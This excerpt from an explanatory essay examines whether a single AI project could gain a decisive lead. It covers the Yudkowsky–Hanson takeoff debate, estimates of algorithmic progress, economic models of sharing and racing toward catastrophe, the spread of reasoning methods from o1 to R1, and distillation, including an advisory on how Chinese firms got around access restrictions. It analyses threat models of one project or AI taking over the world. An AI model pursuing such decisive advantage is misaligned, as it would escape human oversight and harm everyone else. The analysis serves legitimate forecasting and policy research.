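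But a rival with 99 of the steps is only one discovery behind. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a small gap in knowledge can mean a large gap in capability, but not that the gap will last. It will last only if the missing insight is hard to find, or if the leader uses its advantage so quickly that the rival's later discovery no longer matters.

Yudkowsky's favorite evidence for jumps of this kind is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to building a nuclear plant. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts Christiano's reply that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI companies search for such changes, so Christiano expected them to leave fewer large ones undiscovered.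 Alexander found this persuasive, but he complained that both men could always produce another analogy, such as computers for Christiano and atomic bombs for Yudkowsky.

### What produced the past gains

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared 230 models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly 20,000 in nine years. They estimated that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, contributed a factor of 7. Because such gains multiply, its share of the total is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%. By this estimate, the Transformer was an important step, but most of the progress came from other improvements.

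In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small modern Transformers, replaced newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the altered models needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components saved less than a factor of 1.5. Together, they saved less than the product of their separate savings. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, Gundlach and colleagues could explain only about a 76-fold gain at small scale.

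They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. For each design they fitted the equation

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the compute used to train it, and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model could remove. A and α are constants that depend on the model's design, and a larger α means extra compute helps more. They found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a Transformer like the 2017 original.

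Setting the two errors equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer. If C is the Transformer's compute, the LSTM's required compute grows as C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33, so the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.33. The advantage a little more than doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the training compute that the trend among notable AI models implies for 2023:

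| Innovation | Reduction in compute needed | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers instead of LSTMs | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Progress here is far lumpier than in Hanson's locomotive example. One insight, an architecture, accounts for nearly three quarters of the gain, although in Hanson's experience the choice of architecture never made a huge difference. AI Impacts' list of things that could change his mind includes big innovations that greatly improve a system's performance.

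But the gain from this insight came gradually, as developers spent more on compute. With 10^15 operations of training compute, which is tiny by current standards, Transformers and the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8. A single large insight can therefore produce years of fairly smooth progress, and its owner needs a lot of hardware to benefit fully. A private insight of this kind would be worth most to a developer that was already ahead in compute.

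The Transformer did not stay private either. Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI, a competitor, built its GPT models on it. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for balancing model size and data, and in 2022 DeepMind published a better one, known as Chinchilla. The record therefore contains at least one very large insight, but because Google published it, we can't tell how far ahead the company would have got by keeping it secret.

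### How firm the measurements are

Gundlach and colleagues measured LSTMs up to about 10^17 operations and extrapolated to more than 10^22. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI. Small errors in α have a large effect over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two values of α by 25% in one check, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two large innovations still accounted for most of it. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large scale than Transformers, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

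Ho thinks better training data may also explain much of the progress. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of them. Over that period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by 3.7.

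The experiment couldn't have detected either of the large insights, even though its result seems to favor small ones. Its earliest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, and Patel and Han chose the best balance of model size and data for every combination. They therefore measured the progress that remains once those two insights are in place, about 51% a year from data and 24% a year from recipes. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

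Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of a few big innovations. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, as a twofold gain at any scale. Two other groups found that this gain also grows with compute, and estimated it at 7-fold and 20-fold for large training runs.

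Language models seem to have improved through a few large insights and a steady supply of small ones. The Transformer's share of that improvement is uncertain but not small, since even Ho and colleagues put it at a fifth. All of these studies mainly concern initial training. They largely leave out the later training that taught models to reason, and any techniques that companies haven't published.

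### What past insights can't settle

A large insight may still lie ahead. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence, so he has a stake in being right. A long run of small steps would be weak evidence against his prediction, because a local takeoff might need only one large insight.

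Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, and those methods could be larger or smaller advances than past ones. More compute could also make an insight harder to keep secret. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at current scales that other developers would probably notice.

Human researchers at many organizations made the discoveries in this record. If AI takes over the research, a project with far more AI researchers than its rivals could find most of the small steps itself. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find just by running tests. In the example with two projects and 100 steps, a project that found 90 of them would need no large insight to be about 250 times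 as efficient as its rival.

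## Trade in insights between projects

If the ten projects in the example with 100 small steps told one another what they knew, each would gain a lot and none would be ahead. AI developers share some of what they learn by publishing papers, releasing models, licensing technology and selling services. But ideas are harder to sell than chips or electricity, and a project that expects to win may prefer not to share its own.

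### Why ideas are hard to sell

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the main difficulty of selling an idea. Buyers can't judge its value until they see it, but once they have seen it, they don't need to pay for it. The problem is worst for short, general ideas. DeepMind's 2022 finding about the balance between model size and data was essentially to train smaller models on more text. If DeepMind had tried to sell this finding, any rival that heard the sales pitch would have learned most of it without paying.

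Sellers can partly get around this by asking the buyer to sign a nondisclosure agreement, or by selling the whole company along with the people who understand the idea. They can also patent the idea before describing it, but a patent protects a particular machine better than a general insight. For example, Google's competitors build Transformers even though Google has a US patent on the Transformer.

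Arrow also noticed that society benefits most from an idea when everyone can use it free, since passing it on costs almost nothing. But then nobody has much reason to pay for the research.

In 1990 Paul Romer, another economist, made these properties of ideas the basis of a theory of growth. Ideas are nonrival, which means that any number of people can use the same one at once. They are also only partly excludable, because an owner can prevent some uses but not others. The holder of a patent on a device can stop competitors from making it, but can't stop them from reading the patent and learning something that helps them design a different device. In Romer's model, the stock of ideas A grows according to

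dA/dt = δHA

where H is the amount of skilled labor in research and δ is a constant for how productive it is. Every researcher works with the whole of A, whoever discovered it.

A project that keeps its discoveries private draws only on its own stock of ideas, not a common one. Suppose two projects start with the same stock and each follows Romer's equation, but one has twice the research staff, so its stock grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and the other's at 50%. If both keep their discoveries secret, after three years the bigger project has about 20 times (e^3) as many ideas as it started with, and the smaller has about 4.5 times (e^1.5). If they share everything and never duplicate work, the common stock grows at 150% a year, and after three years both have about 90 times (e^4.5) as many.

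Sharing therefore gives the bigger project more than four times as many ideas but takes away its lead. Whether it agrees to share depends on whether it cares more about how much it knows or about how much more it knows than its rival. Real research probably doesn't sustain returns as high as those in Romer's equation, but the leader still faces the same choice, with less to gain from sharing.

### Yudkowsky's architecture barrier

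In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (3 December 2008), a post that Yudkowsky and Hanson reprint, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would have trouble trading insights even if they wanted to. He pointed to how people built AI at the time. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games, but nobody sold an understanding of chess that could be plugged into it. It was easier to give each new program some standard examples and let it learn everything from scratch.

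Yudkowsky expected sharing to be difficult even between AIs running identical code. If two of them each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it, so they in effect think in different languages. They could look at the same apple to find a concept they have in common, then gradually build a shared vocabulary. AIs with different designs would find this much harder. Yudkowsky had seen the designs presented at conferences on general AI and found it very hard to imagine any two of them exchanging what they had learned.

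He thought that as AIs became more sophisticated, their knowledge would at first get harder to share, and that it might get easier only after a takeoff had begun. Cheaper computing would also give projects less reason to trade insights, because they could pass on raw data and let each AI do its own learning.

Similar barriers apply to improvements in an AI's code. An AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. Yudkowsky concluded that if projects stayed as different from one another as they were in 2008, their self-improvements would "definitely stay put, not spread".

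Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs would need to trade much. He took Hanson to be predicting specialized AIs that would depend on one another's skills. But he thought that a machine able to do biology research as humans do it would need a whole mind, which could learn many other jobs. He compared a humanlike AI with only one skill to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

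He conceded that abstract insights would be easier to trade. An AI that invented a new general algorithm for a task many minds perform might find it well worth selling. But few algorithms had ever come into general use. And an AI that could understand such an insight and work out how to build it into itself could already do AI theory, the ability he expected to set off the fastest growth. For AIs to trade insights during a takeoff, many of them would have to reach that ability before any of them took off. He also allowed that AIs with a common design might share what they learned if their makers built them to do so, and that superintelligences would probably overcome translation problems eventually.

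This concession matters more than Yudkowsky allowed, because human researchers can trade insights too. They can already do AI theory, and if people at one project can read about another's insight and rebuild it for their own system, the two AIs don't need to exchange it directly. The barrier would keep an improvement local only if outsiders couldn't understand it, or if improvements came too fast for people to pass on.

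### Hanson's falling barriers

In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson summarizes Yudkowsky's argument that a machine improves faster than a human brain, and eventually wins, because it can rewrite all of its code. But other machines could rewrite their code too, and might learn from the first. In a comment later that month, Hanson told Yudkowsky that the key point he was waiting for him to argue was why one AI's innovations wouldn't soon spread to the others.

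Hanson thought that barriers to sharing explained how unequal the gains from past jumps in growth had been. Useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another. Once the ancestors of humans had evolved important improvements to the brain, chimpanzees had no way to get them, and the improvements could spread only as humans did. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and communication. Differences in language and culture slowed this spread, but it still limited how far the first people to have an innovation could get ahead. In an even earlier and more extreme case, our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth.

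Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) offers three possible reasons why first movers gained less with each jump. First, information sharing improved, and people who can learn an insight don't have to be displaced by those who had it first. Second, groups came to depend on one another over larger and larger areas, which makes it harder for one to displace the rest. Third, if innovators keep their advantage for a fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double, and each doubling takes fewer generations than it used to, the advantage has fewer generations in which to build up. Hanson considered the trends in sharing and dependence more robust.

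A reader pointed out that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret because rivals can usually work them out from what they see, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. This is a good objection even on Hanson's terms, because if barriers to information determine who gains, a technology that raises those barriers could reverse the trend.

In the 2016 conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, he used the Industrial Revolution as an example of how trade spreads knowledge. He argued that Europeans were better than others at producing innovations but needed to trade with the rest of the world, which was still ahead in some areas, so their innovations spread and Europe did not gain a decisive advantage. Yet European powers ruled much of the world for a time, and many countries took more than a century to industrialize, which suggests that knowledge can spread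 too late to help the people who lacked it.

Hanson answered the architecture argument in *Shared AI Wins* (6 December 2008). He wrote that almost every new technology first appears in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. People gradually find out what works, and the popular designs become standard, partly because using what everyone else uses has advantages. After that, competitors mostly make small changes to the standard design, and anyone who sticks with an unusual one tends to lose out. Hanson thought the conference designs were incompatible because visionaries had made them, and that commercial developers would try much harder to follow standards and share their sources.

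He also expected AI to need a great deal of "content", meaning the many small, modular pieces of knowledge in a system, including facts and good habits of attention. He used "architecture" for a system's most important and least modular features. The next day, in *Wrapping Up*, Hanson imagined a large community of developers with common architectures, whose AIs improve mainly by accumulating shared content. He thought the whole industry might grow very quickly, but found it hard to see how one project could get vastly ahead.

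For a single project to take over the world, architecture would have to matter much more. Hanson imagined a project finding twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its system's effectiveness and giving it just enough of a boost to find the next. Together they would multiply effectiveness by 2^20, or about a million. He thought even that would be nowhere near enough for a tiny project to take over the world, and he had seen no evidence of such a series in AI research.

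### What happened to the barriers

AI designs converged, as Hanson predicted. In 2008 researchers were trying many unrelated approaches, but today nearly all leading language models are Transformers or close relatives. Many researchers also use the same free software, such as PyTorch, which Meta developed. A change to one model's code now often works in another. In 2022, for example, Tri Dao, then at Stanford, and his colleagues released FlashAttention, a program that performs a Transformer's central calculation faster without changing the result. Other developers could add it to their models, although Yudkowsky had expected this kind of improvement to stay within the project that made it.

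Learned content has been harder to trade. A developer can release a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who downloads them gets everything the model has learned. If two people then train copies of that model further in different ways, they can sometimes combine the results by averaging the weights. Engineers can also connect an image model to a language model with some additional training. But averaging usually works only when the models have a common starting point. If two companies train their models separately, neither can copy a particular piece of knowledge from one model's weights into the other's.

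In 2023 a reader went through the debate looking for predictions that events had already tested. He gave each point to whichever man's view would have left a believer less surprised:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Probably emulation | Yudkowsky, slightly |
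| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI work in others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that humans have accumulated? | Not much of it | Yes, a great deal | Unclear |
| Does AI need a few large insights or many small ones? | A few large ones | Many small ones | Unclear |

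He concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall. Other readers disputed all three points that went to Hanson. On computing power, one thought AI researchers in 2008 would have got a long way with today's papers and the computers they already had. On sharing, one answered that developers mostly train each new model from scratch without reusing the old one, which is expected on Yudkowsky's view but surprising on Hanson's. Another thought two language models could hardly exchange knowledge except by training on each other's outputs. The disagreement suggests that many of the predictions were too vague to score, and one reader remarked that a prediction may not have been a real forecast if people still argue about how it came out.

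Both sides had a point about sharing, because they were talking about different things. Yudkowsky was largely right that developers would rather relearn content than trade it. But relearning makes insights easier to spread. A company that trains each major model from scratch has no old system to convert, so it can adopt a rival's published method in its next training run, though it has to get the computing power for that run some other way.

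The 2008 argument also assumed that AIs able to do AI theory would appear just before a takeoff or after it had started. Anthropic reports that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, and several other developers have models that can read papers and write research code. These models have similar designs and learned from much of the same text. If they take over more of the research, they could probably explain an insight to one another as well as people can, though their owners might not let them.

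### Selling access and giving models away

Most leading developers sell access to their models without handing over the models themselves. The model runs on the developer's computers, and customers receive only its answers. This largely solves Arrow's problem, because customers can try the model on their own work before they commit to paying for it, without learning how the developer trained it. Rivals can still learn something from the answers.

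Selling access to a model spreads the benefits of an insight without revealing the insight itself. It can also give rivals some of the advantage the developer would otherwise have kept. Suppose a developer has a model that makes AI research 50% faster. If it sells access to everyone, including its competitors, they all speed up equally and their relative positions stay the same. If its own staff have the model for six months before anyone else does, they do nine months' worth of research in that time while their rivals do six.

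Licensing the method would also earn the leader money, but the two sides may not be able to agree on a price. A follower will pay no more than catching up is worth to it, and the leader will want at least what its lead is worth. If the leader could use its lead to charge monopoly prices, the lead may be worth more to it than catching up is worth to the follower, in which case no price would suit both. A deal is even less likely if being ahead helps the leader get further ahead.

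Yudkowsky thought competitors would share more insights if they had similar values and expected their rewards to rise smoothly with their results, instead of seeing themselves as racing for a single decisive prize. Hanson suggested that developers who feared a rival might succeed first could exchange shares in one another's companies. Each would then gain from the others' success and have less reason to keep secrets from them.

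Some developers give their models away. This costs least when a company earns its money elsewhere, as Meta did from advertising when it released its Llama models. Giving models away also suits a developer that is behind, since it has no lead to lose and may benefit when outsiders improve its model. Developers can still attach conditions. Meta let nearly anyone use Llama 2 free of charge, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a license. This made Llama 2 partially excludable in Romer's sense, with the limits aimed at Meta's largest competitors.

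Releasing a model openly doesn't necessarily reveal the insight behind it. The weights and the code that runs them show the model's architecture, but not its training data or most of its training method. A published paper can describe the rest. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

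A secret shared by several developers becomes public if any one of them publishes it. Suppose five developers know a method, and each independently has a one in five chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that none of them does is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

### What full publication would do to a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to work out how AI labs would behave if they all had to publish everything at once. In the model, N labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy what every lab has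 at stake.

The model's central quantity is V, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total risk. (Risk here means the monthly chances of catastrophe added up over the whole race.) A lab slows down until V falls to the value it puts on arriving a month sooner. For a lab that keeps its findings private, this happens when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term has a factor of N because each lab counts only its own 1/N share of the risk its research adds. The second term comes from the contest for the prize. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right side is about 8.3% a month, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest.

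Now suppose every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so the second term disappears. Any research a lab does also moves all the labs forward together, which means that its effects on the risk and on the arrival date both carry the same factor of 1/N. The two factors cancel, leaving

V = r

This is the same condition that the labs would choose if they set one common pace to maximize their joint payoff.

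| | Share of computing power spent on research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Immediate publication, or one common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts of what real labs would do. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend 50% on research. The more general result is that complete publication removes both the lead and the reason to race for it.

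Sharing slows research in Gan's model, though it speeds research up in Romer's, because Gan's labs choose to slow down once speed no longer wins them anything. Gan's model leaves out any gain in speed from pooling discoveries. If pooling did help, labs with these incentives could keep the same pace while each doing less research. But if real labs kept spending half their computing power on research, publishing everything would probably end the race sooner.

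The result also assumes that labs publish their findings, but each lab would do better to read its rivals' findings and hold back its own. Gan notes that labs would again have a reason to speed up if research were kept private or published after a delay. With κ = 0.075, a three-month head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 1.25, and a one-year head start by 2.5. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

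Finally, Gan gives every lab the same computing power. In reality, the developer with the most chips could publish everything it knew and still be the first to use each new method on a large scale.

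## Imitation of what rivals can see

A project that publishes and licenses nothing still reveals some of what it knows when it sells a product. AI developers can hardly avoid this, because they need customers or investors to pay for more computers, and both want to see what they are paying for. Rivals can look at the same product and try to make one like it.

### What a product gives away

Rivals first learn that the result is possible. This helps more than it might seem to, because researchers who don't know whether a problem has a solution tend to give up on it. Suppose a laboratory can think of ten approaches to a problem. It believes there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them works and a 50% chance that none does, and it has no idea which one to try first. Each failure makes the remaining approaches look a little better, but it also makes it likelier that nothing will work. If a rival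 then shows that one of the ten does work, the odds change:

| Approaches that have failed so far | Chance that the next one works, if nobody has solved the problem | Chance that the next one works, if a rival has solved it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 7% | 20% |
| 9 | 9% | 100% |

A laboratory that only funds attempts with at least a 10% chance of success would start only after seeing the rival's product, and would then have no reason to stop before it succeeded. A demonstration often also narrows the list of approaches. If it lets the laboratory rule out five of the ten, the average number of attempts needed falls from 5.5 to 3.

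Rivals can roughly estimate what a product costs to run from its price, since the running cost can't be higher than the price unless the seller loses money on each sale. If a company charges a tenth of what its rivals spend on providing the same service, they can guess that a much cheaper method exists, or that the company is covering its losses with investors' money. They can learn little from the price about how much the company spent on development.

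Rivals can also buy the product and see how it behaves. If it is an AI model that runs on its developer's computers, they can ask it millions of questions and keep the answers, though they can't take it apart as engineers do with a new machine.

Outsiders still can't see the training data, the settings or the developer's many failed attempts. Those attempts may have been the developer's largest expense. An imitator avoids most of that expense without learning what they were, because it can aim straight for something that works.

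### How long copying took in other industries

For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

Knowing how something works is only part of copying it. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Mansfield later described their method in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For each product, they compared the inventor's costs with an imitator's, counting everything from research to factories and the start of marketing. They also compared how long each firm took from the start of its research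 to the launch. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the researchers relied on the inventing firms' estimates.

On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long, but both ratios varied widely. The cost ratio was below 40% or above 90% for about half the products, and the time ratio was below 40% or above 100% for about half, so some imitators took longer than the inventors had.

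The two studies suggest that a lead depends heavily on when the rival starts. Suppose an innovator needs three years from the start of its research to the launch, and an imitator needs 70% of that, or 2.1 years. If the imitator starts on the day of the launch, it will be 2.1 years behind. If it hears about the project 12 to 18 months after the innovator began and starts immediately, it will launch only one to seven months after the innovator. The gap would probably be longer in practice, because the imitator would have no finished product to study for most of its development time.

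For about one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing. Often this was because the inventor's long experience with related products had given it know-how that patents did not disclose and rivals could not easily get. Mansfield also found that firms that spend heavily on research tend to adopt other firms' technology quickly. A rival has to be fairly capable already to use what it sees.

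Patents gave limited protection against imitation. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The typical patent raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and firms thought that about half of their patents had delayed competitors by less than a few months. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and faster, because the application would have disclosed what the firm was keeping secret.

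Researchers who track citations find longer delays. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common lag between one firm's scientific paper and another firm's citation of it averaged 3.3 years. The same method gave 4.8 years for the same companies' technology. These figures are consistent with Mansfield's because he asked when rivals knew, while a citation appears only after the second firm has done some work of its own and written it up.

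An AI imitator doesn't need to build a factory if it already has enough chips, which should make copying faster than in the industries Mansfield studied. But an AI model on a server is harder to inspect than a drug, which should make copying slower. Mansfield noted that without patents, rivals could often have worked out what a new drug contained and started producing it quickly and cheaply.

### From o1 to R1

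On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Earlier models could do this too, but OpenAI trained o1 to do it much better by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave rivals a good idea of where to look. It attributed the model's improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and it included graphs in which o1's accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more compute to train it or let it think longer. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, OpenAI's previous model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

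OpenAI did not describe the learning algorithm, the training questions, how it scored the model's answers or how much compute it used. It published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but customers would see only a summary written by the model. Its reasons for hiding the rest included "competitive advantage" and wanting to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning without showing it to users. Customers did learn how much hidden reasoning each answer took, because OpenAI charged them for it, which Willison complained about in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. In a public talk that October, three OpenAI researchers explained in general terms that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to break problems into steps and correct its own errors.

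Other developers soon released reasoning models:

| Date | Model | Time since o1's announcement | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 10 weeks | Access, with visible reasoning |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 weeks | Weights |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 weeks | Access |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | 19 weeks | Weights and a paper on the method |
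| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | 19 weeks | A paper on the method |

DeepSeek's method turned out to be fairly simple. According to its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started with a general language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it questions whose answers a computer could check. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded each one for being correct and for keeping the reasoning and the final answer in the right format. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others in its group:

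A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r is one answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, but only four are correct and get an extra reward of 1. That extra reward has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

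DeepSeek gave the model no examples of human reasoning at this stage. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It began writing longer answers, checking its work and trying other approaches when it got stuck. This version, called R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added further training to fix that and improve the model on ordinary tasks. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8%, slightly above the score OpenAI had reported for o1 in September.

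If DeepSeek's account is right, it didn't need the chains of thought that OpenAI had hidden, because R1-Zero produced its own and learned from rewards for correct answers. Hiding o1's reasoning kept rivals from copying it directly, but OpenAI had already published the more useful information that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked very well.

Nineteen weeks is not an imitation time in Mansfield's sense, though, because DeepSeek didn't start from nothing in September. It had published its learning algorithm, GRPO, in a February 2024 paper about mathematical reasoning. It might have built something like R1 without o1, only later. DeepSeek also hadn't caught up with OpenAI by January, since OpenAI had announced o3, o1's more capable successor, a month earlier.

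DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that V3-Base may also have picked up knowledge from other companies' models. It says it trained V3-Base on web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text deliberately.

Developers who wanted to copy R1 had a much easier job than DeepSeek had had with o1. In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. By then the two developers had disclosed very different amounts:

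| | OpenAI on o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek on R1, by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General approach | Yes | Yes |
| Learning algorithm and settings | No | Yes |
| How it rewarded answers | No | Yes |
| Raw chains of thought | A few examples | Visible to every user |
| Model weights | No | Yes |
| Training data | No | Samples |

In this case the insight spread in two stages. First, OpenAI's product showed that the approach worked and roughly what it was, and a rival that was already close behind figured out the details. The rival then published those details, which helped everyone else, and OpenAI had no say in that decision.

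### What distillation carries over

Distillation gives imitators a more direct way to use a rival's product. A strong model, the teacher, answers many questions, and developers train another model, the student, to give similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's answers to train several small models that reason in much the same way, including one based on Meta's Llama that has 8 billion weights, compared with R1's 671 billion.

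When the developer can see only the teacher's text, it usually trains the student to minimize

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the next word or piece of a word in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to yₜ given everything before it. L is small when the student is likely to write what the teacher wrote. The formula uses only the teacher's text, not its design, its training data or the method that made it good.

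Distillation transfers behavior more easily than the method behind it. A student model can learn to check its work by training on thousands of answers in which the teacher did so. But its developers haven't learned how to produce a model that develops this habit without such examples, as R1-Zero did. When the leader releases a better model, a company that relies on distillation has to collect a new set of answers.

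The student also learns only what the teacher's answers contain. If nobody asks the teacher about chemistry, the student will not learn the teacher's chemistry. If the teacher's developer hides the chain of thought, the student gets only the solution to a hard problem, which is usually less useful for training than the solution with its reasoning.

A company can go further by taking a distilled student that already reasons fairly well and training it with the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used. This training rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to the teacher, so the student could in principle overtake the teacher on problems with checkable answers.

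*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes several cases. In November 2024, two months after o1's announcement, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it repeatedly.

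The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by whoever was ahead.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

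The agencies said some of the companies got access by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. They sent requests through resellers that strip out user information, and through a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which get around the American companies' regional restrictions. When one route stopped working, software switched to another. The companies also had techniques for extracting chains of thought.

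The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. But a distiller's questions can look a lot like those of a paying customer who uses the model heavily, so a developer that degrades answers too readily will make its product worse for real customers.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

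The two sides disagree about how much distillation matters as well as whether it is acceptable. The agencies called it the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

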